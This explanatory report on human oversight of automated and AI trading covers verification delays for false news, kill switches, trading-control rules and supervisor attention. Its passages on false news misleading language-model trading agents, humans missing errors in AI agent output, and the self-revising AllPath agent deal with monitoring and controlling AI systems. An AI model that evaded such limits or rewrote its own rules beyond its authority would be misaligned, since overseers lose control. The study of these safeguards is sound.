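Suppose trading at once earns 0.5% on a true report and loses 1% on a false one. Waiting exposes nine out of ten false reports, so l is 0.9%. If the profit on true reports fades quickly, leaving 0.1% after the wait, c is 0.4% and the threshold is 31%. If it fades slowly, leaving 0.4%, c is 0.1% and the threshold is 10%. The table shows the average profit per report.

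| Share of reports that are false | Trade at once | Wait, profit fades quickly | Wait, profit fades slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.47% | 0.10% | 0.39% |
| 20% | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.30% |
| 40% | −0.10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| 60% | −0.40% | −0.02% | 0.10% |

When the profit fades quickly, waiting is the best choice only if between 31% and 50% of reports are false. The firm should trade at once on more reliable sources and ignore less reliable ones. A fast strategy therefore gains little from asking a person, because a list of sources can handle most cases, while a slow strategy gains much more.

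The wait also has to be long enough for a denial to arrive. In 2025 a five-minute delay would have ended at 10:14, before CNBC repeated the claim and 19 minutes before the denial. The firm would still have bought on the false claim, at a higher price.

How quickly profits fade depends on the kind of news. Kargarzadeh (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, studied 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 US shares from 2023 to 2026. The average price move in the direction of the news was 2.8 times as large at the close on the day of publication as it was twenty days later, so nearly two-thirds of the move had reversed. The move reversed after softer news, such as product launches and leadership changes, but after news with hard numbers, such as earnings and dividends, prices kept drifting in the same direction for weeks compared with similar shares.

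A firm that plans to hold shares for weeks can therefore take the time to check an earnings report. A trader who waits until the evening to act on a product launch may lose money even if the report is true. These results compare days, so they do not measure the cost of a five-minute wait.

The right value of q also depends on the claim. Suppose that once a century a news agency's account carries a true report of an attack that injures the president, and that once every 25 years hackers use the account to post a false one. Four out of five such reports are then false, so q is 80%, even if almost everything else the agency publishes is accurate. Waiting is then better unless it costs more than four times as much in a real attack as it saves in a hoax. A seller in 2013 stood to lose about 1% at most, so waiting would have to cost more than 4% in a real attack for selling immediately to be better.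 A loss that large is possible, which is a reason to sell a small part of the position immediately instead of doing nothing.

### How well people judge a report

Professional journalists repeated the false reports in 2025 and 2026. They were under time pressure, as a trader would be, and some had doubts. CNBC's David Faber told viewers in 2025 that the channel was still looking for the source, but the channel put the headline on screen less than a minute later.

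The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that the price movement was one reason for believing the headline, Czopek reports. This reasoning is circular if the false headline caused the movement. Each rise in price makes the report look more credible, which brings in more buyers. A reviewer at a trading firm would see the same prices, so the firm should ask for evidence from outside the market.

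People may still act on a story they recognise as false. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that part of us may go on treating a story as true after we know it is false. Trading on a false report can also be rational, since a trader who expects others to believe it can make money by selling before they do.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that studies have found false inputs can also mislead trading agents built on language models. None of the 15 academic designs it examined both checked where a report came from and compared it with other sources. Commercial systems may have better protection.

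None of the four cases compares a person with a language model judging the same report at the same time. A firm could make that comparison by running drills on a closed system, mixing newly invented reports with real ones that neither its staff nor the model has seen. Old hoaxes would not be a fair test, because the model's training data may include how they ended. The firm should record how long each answer takes as well as whether it is right.

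### Dividing the work

People can set many of the safeguards against false news before it arrives. They can choose which sources may trigger trades, decide which outlets count as independent, and set lower position limits for claims that would move a whole market. If a fund will accept a loss of 0.1% of its capital on a false report, and the price might reverse by 1%, the position can be up to 10% of capital. For an oil contract that might reverse by 10%, the limit is 1% of capital.

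Software has to apply these rules in the first seconds. Wang and Saxena recommend enforcing loss limits outside the language model, so that the limits still hold when the model treats false news as true. The system can open a small position and alert a person to trace the report to its origin and decide whether to add to the position or close it. If a strategy holds shares for weeks, a person can check the report before the system buys anything.

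The firm should also record what these queries cost. Suppose its reviewers hold up 200 trades of $100,000 each in a fast strategy, and two of the reports behind those trades prove false. With the figures above, waiting costs $400 on each of the 198 true reports, or $79,200 in total, and saves about $1,800 on the two false ones. Even though the reviewers were right to doubt those two, the firm would have been better off with a good source list and no queries.

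## Does a person with a stop button limit losses?

A kill switch stops all of a system's trading, whereas holding back a doubtful news report affects only one trade. People may need the switch in two kinds of emergency. The system may malfunction and send orders that nobody intended, or it may work as designed while the market moves against its positions.

Stopping a malfunctioning system is nearly always right, because each further order is a mistake, but people may stop it too late. If the system is sound, stopping it often loses money because it can make a temporary loss permanent, though a fund that trades with borrowed money may have no choice.

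### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

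The fault dated back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer order, so that the program stopped once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same on-off flag. A technician copied it to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The flag now switched on the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

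Knight's staff had a chance to find the mistake before it lost any money. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began sending a group of them e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 in total. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them. More prominent warnings might not have been enough, since a Citigroup trader clicked past a whole list of them in 2022.

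When the market opened, the eighth server began processing 212 customer orders. Without the counter, it kept sending new orders for each one long after it was complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per customer order. It ended up with $3.5 billion of stocks it had never meant to buy and short positions of $3.15 billion in others. The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight made up more than half of the trading volume.

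Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not show the limit for each account, sent no alerts and fell behind when volume was high. The positions were in an account that also held shares from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, presumably because it was the most recent change. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

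The team was trying to diagnose the problem, which is hard to do in minutes, but disconnecting the router did not require a diagnosis. The fault cost Knight about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute pause would have saved about $100 million. If that pause had cost $1 million in lost business, a 1% chance of a fault would have been enough to justify it under the stopping threshold derived earlier.

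### What an automatic limit would have changed

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected, counting purchases and short sales together. But Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders.

Knight's final positions came to $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, Knight was adding about $2.5 million a second. It eventually lost about 7 cents on each dollar of positions. The table uses these two rates to give a rough estimate of the loss if trading had stopped earlier.

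| What stops the router | Time after the open | Positions by then | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $2 million | 1 second | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| Automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| A person who acts after 5 minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| A person who acts after 15 minutes | 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
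| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The estimates for the earlier stops are probably too high, because the positions may have grown more slowly before the failed repair and a small unwanted position is cheaper to sell than a large one. Even so, losses would have been several times larger with a fairly alert person at the stop button than with a generous automatic limit.

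A limit of $2 million might also have stopped the router on ordinary busy days, and staff who see frequent false alarms tend to raise the limit or switch it off. A better check would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Filling a normal order never requires a broker to trade more shares than the customer asked for, so a rule against that would have caught the fault almost at once and rarely raised false alarms. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

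Only some automatic controls would have worked. Knight already limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but the limit did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would not have blocked a faulty order at a normal price.

Knight's managers had the means to limit losses and some warning of the risk. Some of one trading group's strategies already shut down automatically when they breached limits on profits and losses. In October 2011, another desk lost nearly $7.5 million when, after a weekend test, it mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight changed the controls on that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

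Once Knight held the positions, no limit or kill switch could have removed them. The fault was over by then, and the firm had to decide whether to sell at once at bad prices or wait and risk worse ones.

### Sound models in a bad week

Many quantitative funds faced that decision in August 2007, although their software was working. The funds were market-neutral, meaning they had bet about as much on shares rising as on shares falling, so a general fall in prices should have hurt them little. Many of them still lost large sums over the same few days.

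To see what happened, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple market-neutral strategy in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). It buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. The position in share *i* is

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return of all the shares and N is their number. Suppose four shares returned 3%, 1%, −1% and −3%. The average is zero, so the strategy bets against the first two and buys the last two, with three times as much in the shares that moved by 3%. It earns money if some of these moves reverse.

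Khandani and Lo's strategy lost about 1.2% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained about 5.9% on Friday. An investor who held on for all four days lost about 1%, while one who sold everything on Thursday evening lost about 7%. A supervisor would probably have felt the most pressure to sell that evening.

Selling early, on Tuesday evening, would have lost about 1%, the same as holding on. But a loss of that size is a weak reason to shut down a strategy, and a supervisor who waited for stronger evidence before selling would have lost more.

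The strategy chooses new positions every day, and Friday's gain came from positions based on Thursday's price moves. If someone had used a kill switch on Thursday afternoon to block new orders without selling anything, the fund would have held positions based on Wednesday's moves on Friday. Those positions might have recovered less, or not at all.

### Why survival can require selling

Most market-neutral funds use leverage, which means they borrow to hold larger positions. They do this because the gap in returns between the shares they buy and those they bet against is usually small. A fund with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions has a leverage of eight, so a 1% loss on its positions costs it 8% of its capital.

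After losses, the fund can either sell some positions each evening to bring leverage back to eight or keep $800 million of positions whatever happens. The table shows the capital left under each policy, with an unleveraged fund for comparison.

| End of day | Strategy's return | No leverage | Leverage kept at eight | Positions kept at $800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.2% | $98.8 million | $90 million | $90 million |
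| 8 August | −2.8% | $96.0 million | $70 million | $68 million |
| 9 August | −2.9% | $93.2 million | $54 million | $45 million |
| 10 August | +5.9% | $98.8 million | $79 million | $92 million |

The fund that kept its leverage at eight times had lost about 46% by Thursday and was still down about a fifth on Friday. It had cut its positions to about $430 million by Thursday evening, so it earned only about $25 million from the rebound. The fund that sold nothing earned $47 million and finished 8% down.

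The fund that sold nothing looks better only because the losses stopped when they did. By Thursday evening it held almost $18 of positions for each dollar of capital, and its lenders would have had to accept that much leverage in the middle of a crisis. Two more days like Thursday would have wiped it out, while the fund that sold along the way would still have had about $32 million.

A leveraged fund also has more reason to stop early. If it had sold everything on Tuesday evening, it would have lost about 10%, compared with 21% for the fund that carried on at a leverage of eight. An automatic loss limit of 10% would have limited the loss to nearly the same amount if the fund could have sold quickly without moving prices, but it probably could not have done so in a week when many similar funds were selling.

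The most useful human decision was the choice of leverage, made before the crisis. With $400 million of positions instead of $800 million, the fund would have fallen to $72 million on Thursday and finished at $96 million without selling anything. Its leverage would have peaked at about 5.5, well below its starting level with $800 million of positions. But in quiet times it would have earned only half as much from its trades.

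### One fund's exit is another fund's loss

The real losses probably began when someone else decided to stop. Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that at least one large market-neutral portfolio was sold off quickly, mainly to raise cash or reduce leverage. These trades moved prices against other funds with similar positions, as happened again in January 2026.

The first seller may have been satisfied with its share model. The 2007 paper suggests the seller was a fund with several strategies, or a bank's own trading desk, that had lost money on credit. Its lenders may have demanded more collateral (a margin call), or its managers may have chosen to cut risk. Selling liquid shares could have been a sensible way to raise cash, even if the shares were good investments.

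The price moves of 7 and 8 August led other kinds of share funds to reduce their positions too, which deepened many of their losses on 8 and 9 August. Cutting risk may have been prudent for each manager, but together their trades moved prices against everyone still holding similar shares.

In a later study with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) infer that market makers also suddenly withdrew capital, starting on 8 August. Their simulated fast market-making strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. The study also found signs of an earlier sell-off that began at 10:45 on 1 August, and its portfolios of shares chosen by valuation showed trouble from July until the end of the year. Friday's rebound therefore didn't mean that every quantitative strategy was safe again.

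These explanations rest on simulated returns and market prices, not on the funds' accounts. They do not identify the first seller or show how much any manager gained or lost by selling. The evidence is good enough to explain why stopping can be costly, but not to show how often the people who stopped were right.

On Thursday evening, a manager could have checked that the fund's orders matched the model's output and ruled out a fault like Knight's. It was much harder to tell whether the signals had stopped working or rival funds were being forced to sell. The manager could have looked for company news that explained the moves and asked brokers whether similar funds were in trouble. Even with the correct answer, the manager would not have known whether the forced selling would end on Friday or a week later.

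### Five seconds in May 2010

An exchange can stop trading for everyone at once, which a single fund cannot do. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 lets us compare such a pause with traders' own decisions to withdraw. US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash and reported the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The account below follows the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

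At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company chose an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

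The volume rule made matters worse. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume rose although few new buyers had arrived, so the algorithm sold faster.

At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini market for five seconds. By then, the buy orders waiting in that market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. IFM (2011) explains that the control, called stop logic, pauses trading if carrying out these orders would push the price beyond a set range. During the pause, traders can still enter, change or cancel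 orders, but no trades take place.

Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to recover, even though the original algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. CME Group (2010) says the pause let traders supply the missing buy orders and so led to the rally, but CME owns the exchange and has an interest in saying so. The price hit its low just as the pause began, so nobody can know how much further it would have fallen without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds could be too short if major news broke.

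### Why traders withdrew

The market for individual shares went differently. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after large price moves so that people could assess the situation. The pauses worked as intended, and staff then had to decide whether to resume trading.

The firms had good reasons to hesitate. The prices might have been data errors, the firms' systems might not handle the volume, and the firms might exceed their position limits. Many securities were falling at once, and some traders feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms resumed with wider gaps between their buying and selling prices, while a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

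Traders also worried that exchanges would cancel some trades afterwards. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 after the price has fallen from $40, then sells them at $20 for a profit of $5,000. That evening, the exchanges cancel only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price of $40. The purchase was 62.5% away, so they cancel it, but the sale was only 50% away and stands. The firm has now sold 1,000 shares that it does not have. If it buys them back at $40, it loses $20,000 overall.

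Each withdrawal therefore made sense for the firm. But the exchanges stayed open and kept receiving customers' orders to sell at any price. The only bids left for some of these orders were stub quotes, which dealers post far from the market price because a rule requires them to always quote something. Shares traded for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from pre-crash levels. Someone who sold a $40 share for $17 had to accept the loss, because the price had fallen only about 58%.

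The five-second pause avoided this problem because nobody could trade while buyers were absent. When firms instead withdrew one by one, the remaining buyers faced more and more sellers. The pause also had a fixed end, so traders did not have to guess when others would return. Human judgement did help to restore the market, as most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m., after traders had checked their data and systems. But this took minutes, and many customers had already sold by then.

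The summary does not report how much the firms that withdrew saved or lost. Because prices recovered quickly, some of these firms probably missed profitable purchases, but they could not have known that at the time. Neither their systems nor most of their staff's routines were designed for a market in which everything fell at once.

The SEC responded by extending exchange pauses, called circuit breakers, to individual shares. Under a trial that began in June 2010 for companies in the S&P 500, a price change of 10% within five minutes stopped trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets. The US already had circuit breakers for falls in the whole market, but the crash had not triggered them. CME Group also called for an end to stub quotes and for clear rules, fixed in advance, on which trades exchanges may cancel. Such rules would give traders one less reason to leave the market.

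### What US law requires

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers who send orders to exchanges, whether for customers or with their own money. They must have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, as well as erroneous orders, including duplicates and those with unreasonable prices or sizes. The controls must act before the trade, so a report that alerts somebody afterward isn't enough.

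Knight broke the rule partly because it relied on people to watch its positions after each trade. It had position limits for some trading groups, but these did not count orders still waiting in the market. It also had no firm-wide limit that could block new orders automatically. The SEC also faulted Knight for not giving technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

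Under the rule, people still choose the limits, review the controls regularly and plan for emergencies. A firm's chief executive must also certify every year that its controls comply. Knight failed at this part too. Its compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate without noticing that it mistakenly referred only to "processes" for complying with the rule.

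Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had cost the firm, so the loss was a much stronger reason to install better controls.

A hedge fund's orders have to pass its broker's controls, but those controls may do little to protect the fund. A broker sets limits by how much credit it is willing to risk on the customer. A fund could lose far more than it wants to without reaching those limits, so it needs tighter ones of its own.

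### Kill switches and alerts in Europe

The European Union regulates trading algorithms under MiFID II, its main law on investment services. RTS 6, the regulation that sets out the technical details, requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately withdraw all unexecuted orders, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains. Firms must also test their algorithms under extreme but plausible conditions and assess their own compliance every year. Britain kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

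RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk-control function independent of that trader to monitor the algorithm's trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The rules also require a throttle that disables a strategy after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member re-enables it.

Together these rules address most of what went wrong at Knight. A throttle could have stopped the router within seconds. If the throttle had failed, an alert would have reached someone with a kill switch. But people still have to set the number of executions that triggers the throttle. They also have to decide when to use the kill switch, because RTS 6 does not specify a loss at which they must use it. The throttle stops trading automatically and needs a person only to restart it, which is safer than needing a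 person to stop it.

None of this solves the problem of August 2007, because the law does not cover whether a fund should sell its existing positions. A regulator could not easily write such a rule, since forcing every fund to sell after the same loss would make them all sell together.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten British firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and at many firms a server blocked any order that breached them. However, some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for these controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. In an emergency, staff at such a firm could lose time finding somebody with the authority and knowledge to act.

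The review also found that some firms tested under too few kinds of market conditions. Better firms added new periods of market stress to their tests soon after they occurred. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's tests, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed them. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for formal assurances of progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

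The published findings do not cover kill switches, so they don't show how quickly staff can use one. A firm could measure this in unannounced drills on a test system, recording how long staff take to notice a fault, find the right person and stop the orders, and whether they try to repair the system first, as Knight's team did.

The newest European guidance is the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, announced in February 2026 (ESMA, 2026). It is written for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. It covers testing, governance, outsourcing and controls on orders, and touches on artificial intelligence. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect (CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*).

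Adding a person does not exempt a firm from the rules. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading still counts as algorithmic if a program determines any single feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing, even when people intervene. The exceptions are programs that only route orders or process completed trades. A fund whose traders approve every order a model proposes therefore still needs the automatic limits and the kill switch.

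## Do human supervisors notice what needs correcting?

A stop button is useful only if somebody notices that something is wrong. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on 97 e-mails about the fault, and at Citigroup in 2022, a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Supervisors can miss errors even when they are looking for them. In a small 2026 experiment, people checking an AI agent's answers missed nearly half of the wrong ones.

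### Why attention fades

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review decades of research on automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily, and on related problems. These include anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve repeated requests stop paying close attention.

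Alert fatigue is the same problem with warnings, and it can develop for sensible reasons. If only 3% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, a supervisor who dismisses every alarm unread is right 97% of the time. This habit saves time on most days, but dismissing a real alarm may lose the firm a lot of money.

Vigilance also fades when a system works well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about its current state. A trader whose model runs for a year without a fault gets no practice in dealing with faults that year. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents, though they ran no experiment. They cite research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that code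 was correct because it had passed automatic tests.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured how well people check an agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. They checked four answers using the usual display, a list of the agent's steps with screenshots, and four using a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

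Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the usual display and 77% with the new one. The difference is two answers out of 48, which could easily be chance. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. When they missed an error, the new display made them more confident, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the usual display.

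The green ticks in the new display may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so an unmet requirement still got a tick if that reasoning wrongly treated it as met. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

The study had only 12 participants, so the true miss rate could be quite different. A trader may know a market better than these participants knew their topics. But the participants had only eight answers to check, half of them wrong, whereas a trading supervisor may wait months for a serious error.

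### Citigroup's mistyped basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London tried to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the order system's field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's value. At about $7,684 per unit, this created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

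The trader checked the order by looking at a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, although other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which traders cannot override, and the rest were soft warnings, which they can. These numbers come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. One of them, at the bottom of the list, should have given the value of the whole basket, but it said only that the figure was unavailable for lack of market data.

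The last window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, or more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked OK.

| Check | Who or what acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value field on the order screen | Trader | Saw the expected number and continued |
| Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares per order | Software | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft warnings | Trader | Overrode all of them |
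| Final confirmation of $196 billion | Trader | Clicked OK |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Software | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Controls during trading | Software | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| 284 alerts about large orders | Monitoring desk | Did not escalate them |
| Independent monitoring | Second team | Sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader cancelled |

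The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, while the human checks before trading stopped none of it. An algorithm designed to spread the orders over the day had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 9:10, when the trader cancelled the rest. While the algorithm was selling, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader found the mistake partly by luck. At 9:07, about 11 minutes after sending the orders, the trader opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown a large bet on rising prices, but it showed a fast-growing bet on falling prices. Cancelling the orders took another three and a half minutes and several attempts.

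The staff responsible for watching the orders did worse. The usual monitoring desk was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the trader mistyped the order. The covering desk mainly looked after clients' orders. As prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find the cause, while the 284 alerts about Citigroup's own orders sat in their monitoring system. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. If the orders had sold at a steady pace, stopping them after two minutes would have limited sales to about $200 million and the loss to roughly $7 million.

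According to the FCA, a hard limit on the value of a whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% as a temporary measure during the market turmoil of March 2020, but did not review it until after the incident two years later.

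Alert design had contributed to an earlier loss at Citigroup. In May 2018, the bank was buying and selling the same block of shares for a client in a closing auction. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff split the purchase into smaller orders and resent part of it, but did not see the alert about the sale until after the auction, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The PRA found that the monitoring system had not linked the two orders or ranked alerts by importance.

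The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. Within two weeks of the error, the bank had added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and restored the 5% price threshold. The basket limit is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error could still get through.

### Who supervises the people who change models?

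Citigroup's trader made an honest mistake, but people can also change models or limits without permission. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed one order-size limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank's policy required.

In a more serious case, employees at Two Sigma, a quantitative hedge fund firm, had recognised by March 2019 that people could change important model settings in its database without authorisation. The firm did not adequately fix the problem until August 2023, according to the SEC announcement in Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities* (2025).

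In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes that affected what the firm bought and sold for its clients. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that some funds and accounts earned over $400 million more as a result, while others earned $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025).

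The SEC sued the former employee in September 2025. FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* reports the SEC's allegation that he secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC also alleges that he presented their forecasts as unique when they effectively copied those of other Two Sigma models, and that he received millions of dollars in performance pay as a result. A copied forecast adds no information, but the firm may treat it as independent evidence and take a larger position than it intended.

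Total profit would have been a poor warning sign, because the gains exceeded the losses by more than $235 million. The clients who lost money got nothing from the others' gains. Two Sigma required employees to request approval for changes, but Global Trading quotes the SEC as saying the employee knew nobody would substantively review his requests.

People who can change a model therefore need supervision as much as the model does. A second person whose pay does not depend on the change should review it before it takes effect. Software should record every change and compare the live settings with the approved ones each day. Two Sigma identified the alterations after it began monitoring the database in August 2023, so an earlier daily comparison would probably have found them many months sooner. The same controls should cover staff who set trading limits or override trades.

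### An agent that changes its own rules

An AI agent may also change its own trading rules. The survey by Xia and colleagues includes agents that update their own strategy code, though researchers have mostly tested trading agents in simulations. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) gives a rare account of a self-revising agent in daily use, first with human approval of its changes and then without it.

AllPath manages shares and options for one person, the operator. It trades in a paper account, which uses live market prices but no real money. Each strategy is a file with a reason for the position and rules such as "sell everything below $170". A program without AI checks the rules against prices every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours. After the market closes, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the reasons and rules. The model cannot switch a strategy off or give itself more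 authority to trade.

Code checks every proposal before it takes effect. The current strategy file must still match the one the agent worked from, the version number must go up, and nothing else may change except the reason and the rules. These checks prevent conflicting or unauthorised edits but cannot assess whether a new rule is wise.

From 11 to 27 August 2026, every proposal from the nightly review needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the six proposals and vetoed two. The median decision took 8.8 hours, with a range from 11 minutes to more than three days over a weekend.

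One of the approved changes fixed a real mistake. A rule meant to limit the account's Nvidia holdings set the limit at 12, meaning 12%, but the system measured positions as decimals such as 0.2, so the limit could never take effect. The nightly review found the mismatch in a strategy file that was new to the system.

Both vetoed proposals were to buy chip companies' shares near the market price after a rise. The operator believed the chip industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for lower prices. The proposals had passed every code check, so only the operator could have stopped them. Without performance figures, nobody can tell whether the vetoes made or saved money.

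From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, changes from the nightly review took effect without the operator's approval. There were 56, each applied within about two minutes, and the code checks rejected none. Of the 56 changes, 24 were in a second account that mirrored the operator's real holdings but sent no orders. The operator still had to approve changes that came out of chats with the agent. Of the 57 changes from chats, the operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three.

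The high approval rate in the chats doesn't prove automation bias. The operator had taken part in the conversations that produced the proposals, so they would naturally find most of them acceptable.

The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added on its own, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were a single options rule that the agent had added to four strategies on the same night. The operator may have removed some rules while reorganising a strategy rather than because they were wrong. Even so, the operator continued to review rules after the approval requirement ended, although the rules were now active while they awaited review.

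The operator also found some of the most important faults by hand:

- All four live strategies spent days in draft status, in which the program did not monitor them. Their stop-loss rules were inactive, although every page displayed the strategies normally.
- One screen presented the time of an order as the time of the trade, which misled the operator by 17 hours.
- The broker's system returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time rules on trades that never took place.

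The operator, Zhang, is also the paper's first author, so he is partly assessing his own judgement. People might review more carefully, or panic more often, with real money at stake. The paper reports no returns, and the two periods fell in different market conditions, so Zhang does not claim that either policy was safer. An automatic rule would have restored human approval after a large enough loss, but the account never lost enough to trigger it, so it remains untested.

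### Which decisions deserve approval?

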